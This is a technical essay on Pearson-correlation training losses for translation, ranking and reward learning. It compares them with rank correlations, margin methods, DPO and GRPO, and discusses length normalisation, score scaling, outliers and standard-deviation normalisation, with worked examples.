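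The Pearson loss needs at least three outputs per prompt, and with exactly three it can adjust only the position of the middle output between the other two. It is therefore a method for groups of outputs, and it requires either an automatic metric or raters willing to grade several outputs per prompt.

### Total or average log-likelihood?

Wu and colleagues define the quantity in the loss as the log-likelihood of a hypothesis, and Wu and Monz write it as log p(y | x). Taken literally, this is the sum of the token log-probabilities. But both papers use the per-token average when they estimate quality with a trained model, and neither says whether training also divides by length.

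Dividing the log-likelihood by length makes no difference to r if all the outputs in a group have the same length. But translations of one sentence vary in length, and bad translations are often short because they leave something out. Suppose y1 has 11 tokens, y2 and y3 have 10 each, and y4 has only 5 because it omits half the sentence. With the averages from the example, the total log-likelihoods are −11, −8, −12 and −10, which makes the truncated translation more probable than the best one.

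Under A, using totals instead of averages gives a correlation of 0.23 instead of 0.96, and a direction for y4 of −1.55 instead of +0.06. Training on totals would thus push hard against short, incomplete translations, while training on averages would barely change the likelihood of y4. Neither choice is obviously wrong, because totals are the true log-probabilities and determine which translation is most probable, while averages are the scores used when the model serves as a metric. Anyone reproducing the method has to choose between them before training.

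### Why not a rank correlation?

Wu and Monz point out that Pearson's coefficient, unlike Spearman's and Kendall's, is differentiable and so suits training by gradient descent. Like NDCG, those two change only when two outputs swap places, so their gradient is zero almost everywhere. In the example, raising y1 from −1.0 to −0.81 leaves Kendall's τ at 0.67 and Spearman's ρ at 0.8. Both jump to 1 when y1 passes y2, which is at −0.8.

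The remedy, as in PPA, is to replace this jump with a steep but smooth curve. For Kendall's τ, one can replace the +1 or −1 that each pair contributes with the hyperbolic tangent, which runs from −1 to 1:

$$\tau_t = \frac{2}{k(k-1)} \sum_{q_i > q_j} \tanh\left(\frac{z_i - z_j}{2t}\right)$$

The temperature t sets how steep the curve is. With t = 1, the smooth value in the example is 0.26, far from the true 0.67. With t = 0.1 it is 0.66. But with t = 0.01, the misordered pair contributes a gradient of less than a millionth, so there is again almost no gradient to correct its order.

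For Spearman's ρ, one can smooth the ranks themselves:

$$R_i = 1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \sigma\left(\frac{z_j - z_i}{t}\right)$$

An output's rank is 1 plus the number of outputs ahead of it. To make the ranks smooth, the logistic function replaces the 0 or 1 that each other output adds to this count with a value between 0 and 1. With t = 0.1, the smooth ranks of y1 to y4 are 2.00, 1.14, 2.86 and 4.00, compared with exact ranks of 2, 1, 3 and 4. Applying Pearson's formula to the smooth ranks and the ranks of the quality scores gives a smooth Spearman coefficient of 0.82.

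So differentiability isn't a decisive argument for Pearson, because rank correlations can be made differentiable with one more setting. The more important difference is that both smooth coefficients use only the order of the quality scores, while Pearson also uses the size of the gaps between them. One can also compute the Pearson loss between the log-likelihoods and the ranks of the quality scores. This needs no smoothing, because the quality scores are constants during training, and it pulls the log-likelihoods towards even spacing. Comparing this version with the original Pearson loss would directly show how much of any gain comes from the size of the quality gaps.

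### Correlation losses for images and documents

Researchers who predict the quality of images also train on correlation. Their labels are mean opinion scores, each of which averages many people's ratings of one picture, and they report both Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients. *Decoupling Perception and Calibration*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), uses a large vision-language model as a teacher for a small network that outputs a quality score. The small network first imitates the teacher's ratings and its choices between pairs of images, the latter with a Bradley-Terry loss that gives more weight to the choices the teacher made with confidence. Then it trains on a small set of human scores with

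$$L = \mathrm{MSE} + \lambda\,(1 - r)$$

MSE is the mean squared error between predicted and human scores, λ balances the two terms, and r is the correlation over a mini-batch, the small set of training examples the network processes at once.

The loss includes a squared error because the level of an image score matters. When Li and colleagues asked the teacher to score AI-generated images directly, its scores had a correlation of 0.824 with human opinion but were off by 0.263 on average. Pearson's coefficient does not measure this kind of error. Fitting a small additional layer on a tenth of the human scores cut the average error to 0.006 and raised the correlation to 0.907. Their full method reached a correlation of 0.811 on the same images without human scores, 0.899 with a tenth of them and 0.914 with 30%. Those gains reflect the added labels and both terms of the loss, so they do not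 show that the correlation term in particular helps.

Squared error does for images roughly what the supervised term does for translation, but it fixes the slope of the line as well as its height. It is hard to use with a language model because no particular log-likelihood corresponds to a quality of 90, whereas an image score and a human rating are on the same scale. The mini-batch also contains different images, so the correlation compares across inputs, which a loss within groups does not. For translation, comparing across inputs would penalise the model because a hard sentence has improbable translations.

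Document ranking is closer to the language-model case. The group is the list of documents for one search query, and the user sees their order but not their scores, so the loss need not fix the scores' level or slope. Lightning IR, a software library for training ranking models, includes a Pearson loss for such lists. Its documentation page, *PearsonCorrelation*, describes the loss as preserving relative trends across the entire list regardless of the scores' absolute scale, which is close to Wu and colleagues' reasoning.

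The Pearson loss also has a weakness that can be hidden in translation but shows up in search, where relevance labels are often so coarse that many documents share the same one. Suppose one document of four is relevant, with labels of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the model scores them 3, 1, 0 and −1. The ranking is perfect, but r is only 0.88, because r can reach 1 only if the three irrelevant documents have the same score. Pairwise losses skip tied pairs, whereas the Pearson loss uses part of the model's capacity to give tied outputs equal scores. This is appropriate if tied outputs are equally good, but if the rater simply had no finer grade to give, the loss erases score differences that may be correct.

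## Can quality scores be read as distances?

Margin methods and correlation losses both treat a lead of 90 to 60 as larger than a lead of 62 to 60. Order alone supports that judgement, because 62 stays between 60 and 90 under any rescaling that preserves order. The Pearson loss also treats a step from 30 to 60 as being as large an improvement as a step from 60 to 90, but these gaps don't overlap, and an ordinal scale gives no way to compare their sizes.

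### Squares and logarithms

Squaring every score in the running example, or taking its logarithm, keeps the four translations in the same order but changes the spacing between them. Squaring stretches the top of the scale, and taking logarithms stretches the bottom. The table shows the effect with the model's log-likelihoods unchanged.

| Quantity | Original scores | Squares | Logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
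| Pearson's r, A | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Pearson's r, B | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Spearman's ρ, A and B | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Plackett-Luce loss, A and B | 2.28 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Target position of y2 between y1 and y4, B | 47% of the way down | 59% | 34% |
| Direction of y3 in the Pearson gradient, B | −0.11 | −0.27 | +0.06 |

The last row matters most for training. Under B, the Pearson loss makes y3 less likely if the loss uses the original scores or their squares, but more likely if it uses their logarithms.

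Margin methods have the same sensitivity. With the original scores and γ = 0.1, MMPO aims for a 95% win probability both for y1 over y3 and for y3 over y4. If we square the scores and rescale them so that y1 still leads y4 by 60 points, these targets become 98% and 90%. If we take logarithms instead and rescale in the same way, they become 90% and 98%. We can't tell from the four scores alone which version is right.

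### Why the steps might be unequal

Quality scores may not work as distances because human raters can use a scale inconsistently. *Tournesol* (Hoang, Faucon and colleagues, 2021) describes a platform where volunteers judge which online videos deserve wide recommendation. Hoang and colleagues decided against asking for ratings because contributors might overuse the extreme values or use the same value to mean different things. A mathematics video with rigorous reviewers could get a lower reliability score than a sloppier video with lenient ones. Tournesol therefore asks contributors to compare two videos, but it still collects distances by having them record how much better one is on a slider from 0 to 100.

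Standardising within a group removes some of these differences. If one rater grades all the translations of a sentence, that rater's generosity or use of only a narrow part of the scale has no effect. Differences between raters still matter when several of them grade the same group. Suppose that under B a second rater grades y2 and y4 and gives 15 points more than the first would have. The scores become 90, 77, 60 and 45. The order is still correct, so an order-only loss is unaffected, but the target for y2 moves from 47% to 29% of the way down from y1 to y4. If the second rater gave 30 extra points instead of 15, y2 would overtake y1 and the order would be wrong too.

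Automatic metrics apply one standard to every translation, but their steps may still be unequal. It is reasonable to suspect that a learned metric compresses differences near the top of its scale, so that going from 88 to 90 takes as much improvement as going from 60 to 70. In *Navigating the Metrics Maze*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) ask whether a rise from 20 to 21 means the same as a rise from 60 to 61 in BLEU, an older metric that counts the word sequences a translation shares with a reference. They lacked the data to find out, so their study neither confirms nor rules out compression near the top.

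*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* argues that reward models trained on choices produce unbounded, uncalibrated scores, so nobody can set a threshold above which a response is acceptable. This isn't an objection to the Pearson loss, which ignores the level of the scores.

### Exact distances, converted to preferences anyway

In route planning, the score is the route's length, which is an exact number, and a saving of 10 kilometres is the same for long and short routes. Pan, Lin and colleagues nevertheless convert lengths to preferences before training in *Preference Optimization for Combinatorial Optimization Problems* (2025).

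Pan and colleagues work with neural networks that build a route one step at a time, so each complete route has a log-likelihood, as a language model's output does. The usual training method, REINFORCE, changes each route's log-likelihood in proportion to its advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline such as the group's average reward. As the network improves, its routes become nearly equal in length, so the advantages shrink towards zero and learning slows just when the remaining improvements are hardest to find. Pan and colleagues instead compare every pair of sampled routes and train on which is shorter, usually with a Bradley-Terry loss on the log-likelihoods.

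They tested this on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities) and on a delivery problem in which vehicles have limited capacity. The table shows how much longer the networks' routes were than the best conventional solver's on problems with 100 stops.

| Network | Salesman, rewards | Salesman, preferences | Delivery, rewards | Delivery, preferences |
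|---|---|---|---|---|
| AM | 3.40% | 2.86% | 7.69% | 6.82% |
| Sym-NCO | 0.39% | 0.28% | 2.07% | 1.88% |
| POMO | 0.15% | 0.07% | 1.76% | 1.37% |
| Pointerformer | 0.15% | 0.06% | not tested | not tested |

Training was also 1.5 to 2.5 times faster on the three stronger networks. But with only 20 stops, preferences made AM slightly worse on both problems, and on a standard collection of traveling salesman problems unlike the training data, another network improved only from 3.08% to 3.00%.

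Pan and colleagues discard the distances for an optimisation reason that would apply no matter how well the scores measured quality. Dividing by the group's standard deviation also stops the signal from shrinking. Pointerformer already normalised its rewards, yet switching to preferences more than halved its remaining gap. This is some evidence against standardised scores, but the new objective also encourages the network to keep its routes varied, which could explain part of the improvement.

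The POMO result on deliveries comes closer to isolating the effect of order. Pan and colleagues replaced the logistic function with an exponential, which makes the loss linear in the log-likelihoods. Each route's weight is then proportional to the number of routes it beats minus the number that beat it. For four routes, the weights are 3, 1, −1 and −3, whatever their lengths. POMO's usual weight is the reward minus the group average, so the change essentially replaces distances with evenly spaced ranks. Ranks worked better, even though the distances were exact. But ranks also keep the signal at a constant size, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with standardised lengths.

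Route planning also suits order unusually well, because the user keeps the shortest route found and order consistency is enough for that.

### What a metric gap means to people

Human judges agree with a metric more often when the gap between two systems' scores is larger, which is some evidence for reading scores as distances. Kocmi and colleagues used a private Microsoft dataset with human judgements on 6,530 pairs of translation systems. They calculated the difference between the two systems' average metric scores for each pair, grouped pairs with similar differences, 300 at a time, and counted how often people and the metric agreed on the better system. The table shows the gap each metric needs for a given rate of agreement, estimated from curves they fitted to these counts.

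| Agreement with people | CometKiwi, 2022 version | XCOMET-XXL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 70% | 0.33 | 0.76 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 0.53 | 1.24 | 2.34 |
| 90% | 0.85 | 1.99 | never |

For CometKiwi, the log-odds of agreement are close to 2.6 times the gap in every row. MMPO assumes this relationship when it sets its target to σ(γm), with γ = 2.6 per point. The regularity comes partly from the logistic curve, which Kocmi and colleagues chose because it looked right. However, they did not fix the curve's ceiling in advance, and the fitted ceiling was near 100% for CometKiwi but below 90% for BLEU.

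Several things limit how far this supports training on gaps:

- The scores are averages over whole test sets, in which errors on single sentences largely cancel. A gap of 0.85 between two individual translations is much weaker evidence.
- Agreement concerns only which system is better, not how much better it is.
- A gap's meaning can depend on what is being compared. Two BLEU points implied about 90% agreement between a system and its own improved version, but only about 55% between unrelated systems. CometKiwi was much more consistent.
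- Almost none of the systems were language models, and agreement was lower for recent ones. CometKiwi matched people on 84.3% of pairs from 2019–21 and 74.5% from 2022–23, perhaps because the newer systems were closer in quality or the texts more varied.

Wu and colleagues cite these thresholds to argue that people would notice their improvements. Kocmi and colleagues intended the thresholds for this kind of comparison between whole systems. The Pearson loss, however, relies on score gaps between individual translations of the same sentence.

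### Do reward-model gaps track the strength of preference?

Reward models allow a more direct test, because the Bradley-Terry model predicts how often people should prefer the higher-scored response for any given score gap. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) plots a preference model's accuracy against the difference between the scores it gives two responses and compares the result with the predicted logistic curve. The match was slightly worse for a model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data than for one trained on helpfulness data alone. The paper concludes that score differences predict how often people will prefer one model to another, provided the scores stay within the range tested.

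*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models and, for each pair of responses, averaged how much higher they scored the response the human preferred than the one the human rejected. This average gap was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average favored the rejected response. The larger the gap, the more often GPT-4 agreed with the human label, so a large gap seems to be a useful sign that a label is reliable, although GPT-4 is a weak substitute for a second human. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) reports that reward models trained with margin scores predicted people's preferences substantially better than models trained without them.

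All of this evidence is about how reliably people choose one response over another. MMPO's targets represent the same thing, so the evidence supports margin methods fairly directly. The Pearson loss also requires a 30-point step to have the same value at the top of the scale as at the bottom. These studies can't be used to test that, because they pool all pairs with the same gap, wherever they fall on the scale.

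Kaufmann and colleagues propose a measure that would help, the Pearson distance correlation. Over many pairs of items, it correlates the absolute gap between the two true values with the absolute gap between the model's two scores. It ignores direction, so a model can do well on it while getting the order wrong. In the running example it is 0.85 under A and 0.50 under B. But it requires the true values, which are available in simulations but generally not in human data.

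Distances can be useful even if only the order matters in the end. If people strongly prefer y1 to y4 but only slightly prefer it to y2, we can infer that y2 is better than y4 without comparing them directly. We couldn't infer this if we knew only that people prefer y1 to both.

### Averages assume distances too

Methods that use only the order of outputs can still depend on the scale of the scores, because the order often comes from an average. Suppose two metrics score translation P at 80 and 80, and translation Q at 95 and 64. P has the higher average, 80 against 79.5. If we square all four scores before averaging, Q has the higher average, 6,560.5 against 6,400. Squaring preserves the order within each metric but reverses the final preference.

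CPO's training data for translation depend on an average of two metrics, and other datasets average several people's ratings. Averaging treats scores as distances, as does dropping pairs less than 25 points apart. Rescaling the scores doesn't affect an order-only loss once the outputs have been ordered, but rescaling them earlier can.

Expected scores matter for correlation too. *REAL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to grade texts with numerical scores. It proves that when the scores are noisy, predictions have the highest Pearson correlation with them if they are a rising linear function of the expected score. Squared error is lowest when each prediction equals the expected score, so minimizing it also maximizes correlation. In the paper's experiments, a reward based on squared error gave better correlations than one given only for an exactly correct score. This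 shows that it helps to treat 4 as a better guess than 1 when the right answer is 5, but not that using distances works better than using order alone, because the exact-match reward ignored order as well.

### What standardising keeps and what it discards

Even if a metric's points are equal steps, the Pearson loss uses only the relative spacing of scores within a prompt and discards their absolute spread. For example, four translations with scores of 90, 70, 50 and 30 have the same targets after standardising as four with scores of 90.3, 90.2, 90.1 and 90.0. In both groups, the targets are 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. If the log-likelihoods are also the same, so are the loss and the gradient.

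Wu and colleagues expect this normalisation to bring stability, which is useful if a one-point difference in score means different things for different sentences. But if a point means the same for every sentence, the loss gives as much weight to ranking four nearly equal translations as to separating an excellent one from a useless one.

An order-only loss also treats the wide and close groups alike. MMPO with γ = 0.1 doesn't, since its target probability of preferring the best translation to the worst is 99.8% in the wide group and 50.7% in the close one.

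The close group also amplifies errors. If the metric mistakenly gives the last translation 90.4 instead of 90.0, its target jumps from −1.34 to +1.34, from worst to best. The same error of 0.4 points in the wide group changes the target by about 0.005. More generally, if the true scores in a group have standard deviation S and independent errors have standard deviation N, the correlation between measured and true scores is roughly

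$$\frac{S}{\sqrt{S^2 + N^2}}$$

With errors of one point, this is 0.999 for the wide group and 0.11 for the close group, where almost 99% of the variation in the targets is noise.

Training can make the imbalance worse. As the model learns to recognise real differences in quality, r approaches 1 in the wide groups and their gradients shrink, while r stays low in groups where the differences are mostly unpredictable noise. With the same spread of log-likelihoods, the gradient for a group at r = 0.1 is about three times as large as for a group at r = 0.95. If a metric's errors are predictable from the text, the model can also raise r by learning those errors.

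### One terrible translation among sixteen

Outliers cause the opposite problem by hiding real differences. Suppose fifteen of sixteen translations score from 76 to 90, one point apart, and the sixteenth scores 10. The standardised scores of the fifteen range from −1.62 to 1.62 without the outlier, but only from −0.13 to 0.64 when it is included. The outlier's own standardised score is −3.77.

A model can now reach a Pearson's r of 0.97 by giving the fifteen good translations equal likelihoods and the bad one a lower likelihood. If its likelihoods have the same relative spacing as the scores but put the fifteen in reverse order, r is still 0.89, although Spearman's ρ is −0.65.

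This behaviour is defensible if the main aim is to avoid terrible translations, since 10 is far below 76. But it undermines the claim that the loss teaches fine distinctions among good translations. The Plackett-Luce loss is the same whether the outlier scores 10 or 75. ResponseRank is similarly protected because it uses only the order of the gaps, which Kaufmann and colleagues give as a reason for its robustness to outliers.

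### Possible remedies

The Pearson loss, as Wu and colleagues define it, has no safeguard against either problem, and it divides by zero if all the scores in a group are equal. One could drop groups whose spread is below a threshold, ideally one based on the metric's typical error on single sentences. This loses little useful information if the differences in those groups are mostly noise, but it removes the easiest sentences, for which every sample is good.

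A gentler method adds a constant to the standard deviation before dividing. A constant of one point would shrink the close group's targets by about 90% and the wide group's by only 4%. Zhang and colleagues add such a constant when they standardise the advantages in their reinforcement learning, but theirs is 10⁻⁸, which is only large enough to prevent division by zero.

They also clip the standardised values to between −1 and 1 to make training more stable. In the group of sixteen, clipping would change the outlier's value from −3.77 to −1 but leave the other fifteen squeezed together, because the outlier has already inflated the standard deviation. Limiting the raw scores before standardising works better. If we raise the outlier from 10 to 70, the other fifteen run from −1.18 to 1.49, which restores most of their spread. However, this method requires choosing a floor, and all translations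 below it get the same score, whether they are poor or disastrous.

Covariance offers a third way out. If the loss standardises only the log-likelihoods and leaves the quality scores in points, it becomes

$$L = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde z_i\,(q_i - \bar q) = -\sigma_q\, r$$

Each group now counts in proportion to its spread, so the wide group has 200 times the weight of the close one. (Leaving the log-likelihoods unstandardised as well would give the ordinary covariance, but that removes the brake in the gradient, and the model could then lower the loss forever by spreading its likelihoods further apart.)

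However, weighting by spread gives outliers more influence. The score of 10 raises the standard deviation of the group of sixteen from 4.3 to 18.2, which increases the group's weight. Weighting by spread also brings back the problem that led Pan and colleagues to give up distances, because the weights shrink as a model's samples become more alike. This happens only when the model being trained supplies the samples, since the spread of translations from a fixed outside model such as GPT-4o-mini stays the same throughout training.

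## Is correlation the right goal for a model that produces outputs?

Even with perfectly reliable quality scores, a high correlation doesn't guarantee that a model produces good outputs. Wu and colleagues chose correlation over the more usual goal of expected reward, which here means expected quality, the average score of outputs sampled from the model:

$$\mathbb{E}[q] = \sum_y p(y \mid x)\, q(y)$$

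Suppose only three outputs are possible, with quality scores of 90, 60 and 30. The table compares three models that give these outputs different probabilities.

| Model | Probabilities | Pearson's r | Likeliest output | Average sample | Best of five samples, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.340, 0.333, 0.327 | 1.00 | 90 | 60.4 | 86.1 |
| Top-heavy | 0.980, 0.005, 0.015 | 0.75 | 90 | 89.0 | 90.0 |
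| Steep | 0.950, 0.048, 0.002 | 1.00 | 90 | 88.4 | 90.0 |

The flat model has an almost perfect correlation, but its samples are barely better than random picks, which would average 60. The top-heavy model puts the two worse outputs in the wrong order, yet its samples score nearly 29 points higher than the flat model's.

The steep model makes each output 20 times as likely as the next and does well on both measures, so the two goals are compatible. Pearson's r is 1 whenever log-likelihood rises in a straight line with quality. Expected quality also depends on the line's slope, rising from 60 when the line is almost flat to almost 90 when it is very steep.

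### The choice of decoding

Decoding turns a model's probabilities into one output. Translation systems often look for the most probable output, which is called maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding. There are too many possible outputs to check them all, so these systems use beam search. With a beam of size b, the program extends each partial output by every possible next token, keeps the b most probable results and repeats until the outputs are complete.

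Suppose a translation can begin with "The" (probability 0.6) or "A" (0.4), and the best continuation has a probability of 0.3 after "The" and 0.9 after "A". A beam of one keeps only "The" and ends with an output of probability 0.18. A beam of two keeps both openings and finds the more likely output, at 0.36. Wu and colleagues use a beam of five. They did not test exact search, which is intractable, or beams as wide as 200, which require too much computation.

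If the search finds the likeliest output, all three models in the table give the user an output that scores 90. Only the top-ranked output matters in that case, so a correlation of 1 is stricter than the user needs.

The slope still matters indirectly. The best output leads the runner-up by only 0.02 in log-likelihood in the flat model, compared with 3.0 in the steep model, so a tiny error on a new sentence could reverse their order in the flat model. Beam search also drops partial outputs along the way, while the Pearson loss uses only the likelihoods of complete ones, so the search can miss the likeliest translation if its first few words are unlikely.

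When outputs are sampled at random, expected quality is the natural goal. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) measures it on maths problems by drawing 256 answers to each problem and averaging how many are right. The paper also reports the chance that at least one of k answers is right, which corresponds to keeping the best of k samples. The flat model would do poorly on the first measure and much better on the second.

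Dividing each complete output's log-likelihood by a temperature of about 0.0065 would sharpen the flat model until it nearly matched the steep one. But language models apply temperature one token at a time and rescale the probabilities after each token, so the effect on complete outputs is different and harder to predict.

Correlation is the better goal when the likelihood itself serves as a quality estimate. The top-heavy model would estimate quality poorly, because it assigns a higher likelihood to an output worth 30 than to one worth 60. Correlation is a sensible target for Wu and colleagues, who want one model to translate with beam search and to estimate quality. For a chatbot that samples its answers, correlation leaves out the quality of those samples, which users would notice most.

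### Reward maximisation also leads to a straight line

The objective behind DPO, expected reward minus a KL penalty, has an optimal model that satisfies

$$\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \frac{r(x, y)}{\beta} - \log Z(x)$$

Here r(x, y) is the reward, not the correlation. The last term is the same for every output of a prompt, so the log-ratio is a linear function of the reward with slope 1/β. The log-ratio and the reward therefore have a Pearson correlation of 1 across any group of outputs for the same prompt, provided the rewards are not all equal. This makes reward maximisation and correlation more closely related than Wu and colleagues' contrast suggests.

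The Pearson loss is also lowest on a straight line. Unlike this optimum, though, it leaves the slope free and uses the log-likelihood instead of the log-ratio, and both differences have drawbacks.

The slope 1/β determines how much more probable an extra point of quality makes an output. If the reference model gives the three outputs equal probability and the reward is the quality score, β = 10 produces roughly the steep model and β = 1,540 roughly the flat one. The Pearson loss is the same for both. The researcher therefore doesn't have to choose a β to suit the metric's units, but the loss also doesn't control the quality of random samples.

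Wu and colleagues' supervised term, which raises the likelihood of the best sample, partly fills this gap. With total log-likelihoods, the combined loss is 0.08 for the flat model, −0.73 for the top-heavy one and −0.95 for the steep one, so it favours the two models that produce good samples. If the outputs are ten tokens long and the loss uses averages per token, the losses are −0.89, −0.75 and −0.99 in the same order, so the flat model has a lower loss than the top-heavy one. Either way, the supervised term favours a steeper line and sets no limit on how steep it should be. In a real model, the term can also raise the best sample's likelihood by taking probability from outputs outside the group, which need not make the line steeper.

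### What the reference model does

Leaving out the reference model has an advantage for beam search, which uses likelihoods rather than log-ratios. In the running example, the example model gives the four ten-token translations total log-likelihoods of −10, −8, −12 and −20, so y2 leads y1 by 2. If this model is the reference and the reward is q/10, y1 has 2.8 more reward than y2 under score set B, and the optimal model puts y1 first only if β is below 1.4. With β = 2, the log-ratios are a perfectly linear function of the reward, but the most likely translation is still y2, which scores 28 points lower than y1. Under A, where y1 scores only 2 points higher than y2, β would have to be below 0.1.

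A model whose likelihoods have a correlation of 1 with quality always ranks the best translation first. Çağatan and Akgün describe the same advantage for SimPO, which also trains on the likelihood used to rank outputs during generation.

The problem is clearer if we consider every possible output instead of a small group. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible outputs of ten tokens, and nearly all are nonsense. Suppose one output scores 90 and the rest score 0. If log-likelihood rises with score as steeply as it does for the steep model, the good output is about 8,000 times as likely as any other output, but the others together get almost all the probability. To give the good output half the probability, the model would need a log-likelihood gap of 115. Using a reference model avoids this problem because it already gives nonsense almost no probability, and the log-ratio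 only adjusts the reference model's probabilities.

Wu and colleagues avoid it in another way, by calculating the correlation only among likely outputs, which they select with nucleus sampling. They acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate of the correlation over all outputs, but the correlation among likely outputs is more useful. The sampler and the supervised term thus serve part of the reference model's purpose.

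Lambert notes that the reward is at best a proxy for what people want, so optimising it requires some form of regularisation. Çağatan and Akgün explain why the KL penalty is hard to replace with an entropy bonus. The penalty grows as the model moves away from the reference model and pulls it back. An entropy bonus grows when the model makes its own outputs less likely, so it doesn't pull the model back towards the reference.

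In their summarisation runs with the entropy bonus and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters all soon over-optimised the reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model did so at every bonus they tried, even with learning rates ten and twenty times lower. The KL penalty kept that model stable at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. They ran each configuration only once, and none used a Pearson loss.

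These results are a reason for caution about training on fresh samples, more than about Wu and colleagues' main method, which uses a fixed set of translations from GPT-4o-mini. When they let the model sample its own translations, a lower learning rate worked better (10⁻⁵, compared with 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the fixed set). This is consistent with that concern, but it could have other causes.

### The Pearson gradient as a reinforcement learning step

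Group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, is a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning and then used to train its R1 model. For each prompt, the model samples a group of outputs. GRPO standardises their rewards within the group and uses the results, called advantages, to decide which outputs become more likely. With the quality score as the reward, the step is

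$$g_{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde q_i\, \nabla_\theta z_i$$

The step that raises the Pearson correlation has the same sum as its first term:

$$\nabla_\theta r = \frac{1}{\sigma_z} \left[ \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde q_i\, \nabla_\theta z_i \;-\; r\, \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \tilde z_i\, \nabla_\theta z_i \right]$$

The first term raises the probability of better-than-average outputs and lowers the probability of worse ones. When r is positive, the second term limits this effect by lowering the probability of outputs that are already likelier than average.

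The first term is a genuine policy-gradient step, meaning one that estimates how to increase expected quality on the prompt, only under certain conditions:

- The samples must come from the current model. GPT-4o-mini's translations don't qualify, and even Wu and colleagues' own-sample version draws only from the five likeliest tokens at each step.
- The update must be the first one after sampling. GRPO often takes several steps on the same samples and uses clipping to limit how far they can change the probabilities.
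- There must be no KL term, which GRPO may include and the Pearson loss does not.
- Both methods must treat length in the same way. GRPO's original form divides each output's contribution by its length, which matches a Pearson loss on average log-likelihoods. Without that division, it matches a loss on totals.

On fresh samples the second term also has a familiar meaning. The entropy H of a model is minus its average log-likelihood, and a step that raises it lowers outputs that are likelier than average. With total log-likelihoods and large groups, the whole Pearson step is therefore proportional to

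$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[q] + \alpha\, \nabla_\theta H, \qquad \alpha = \frac{r\, \sigma_q}{\sigma_z}$$

This is a step towards higher expected quality plus an entropy bonus of size α. For a fixed α, the best model is the one Çağatan and Akgün derive, in which quality equals α times the log-likelihood plus a constant. But the Pearson loss resets α at each step to the slope of the line that best predicts quality from log-likelihood. The update is therefore zero whenever quality rises linearly with log-likelihood, whatever the slope. In the flat model α is about 1,540, and in the steep model it is 10. GRPO without a penalty has no entropy bonus and would keep moving the flat model towards putting all its probability on the best output.

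With two outputs per group, the Pearson loss gives no gradient. GRPO still works, but *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that standardising the rewards then keeps only the sign of their difference, so GRPO uses only the order of the two outputs.

### The dispute over the standard deviation

Both methods divide by the standard deviation of the group's scores, which researchers have argued about since 2025. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that dividing gives extra weight to questions that are very easy or very hard for the model, because nearly all the rewards in those groups are the same, so the standard deviation is small. The paper calls this a question-level difficulty bias and proposes Dr. GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

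Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the exact effect for rewards of 1 and 0. GRPO's update is the standard deviation times the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers. Without the division, the multiplier is the variance. If one answer in eight is right, the multiplier is 66% of its value for an even split with GRPO, and 44% with Dr. GRPO. In large groups, this changes the goal from the success rate p to

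$$2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$$

An improvement from 5% to 6% then counts about 2.2 times as much as one from 50% to 51%. Like the comparison with the Pearson loss, this result holds for the first step after sampling, without clipping or a KL term.

Extra weight on hard questions may not be a fault. In Bay and Yearick's simulation with 6,000 artificial prompts, GRPO improved on the hardest ones, where Dr. GRPO stalled. In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as an adaptive step size. They show that when a question's rewards vary little, the curvature of its success rate as a function of the parameters is small, so a larger step is safe. Their proof that GRPO converges faster assumes that different questions don't interfere. In their experiments, the division helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically clear difference at 7 billion.

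Other tests with right-or-wrong rewards also found small effects. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* reports shorter wrong answers with Dr. GRPO, but that method also drops the division by length, which is the likelier cause. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) made the same two changes to a 1-billion-parameter model and gained 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points on school maths problems in two runs, about the size of the difference between the runs. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found that, among groups with mixed results, the extra weight was only about 17% larger for the hardest prompts than for easy ones. The hardest prompts also produced such groups less than half as often as easy ones, which had a larger effect than the extra weight.

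The division does more harm when the outcome is random. A model that forecasts events should give calibrated probabilities, but *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) finds that the division pushes it towards overconfidence, while GRPO without the division is approximately unbiased. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds that the distortion can flatten a forecast or shift probability from one outcome to another.

With graded scores, the weight GRPO gives a pair also depends on the rest of its group, and *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (Gaikwad, 2025) proves that GRPO therefore can't be a version of DPO. In the three-output example, the standardised scores of 90 and 60 are 1.22 apart, but they would be 2.05 apart if the third output scored 58 instead of 30. The Pearson loss also weights a pair according to the rest of its group.

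The most relevant evidence for translation comes from *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, which uses a reward model's graded scores. It argues that dividing by the standard deviation amplifies noise when a group's scores are close together. Standardising gives the Pearson loss the same weakness. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's win rates on two tests, judged by GPT-4o, after GRPO training with and without the division.

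| Reward | AlpacaEval, divided | AlpacaEval, not divided | Creative writing, divided | Creative writing, not divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 61.1% | 68.1% |
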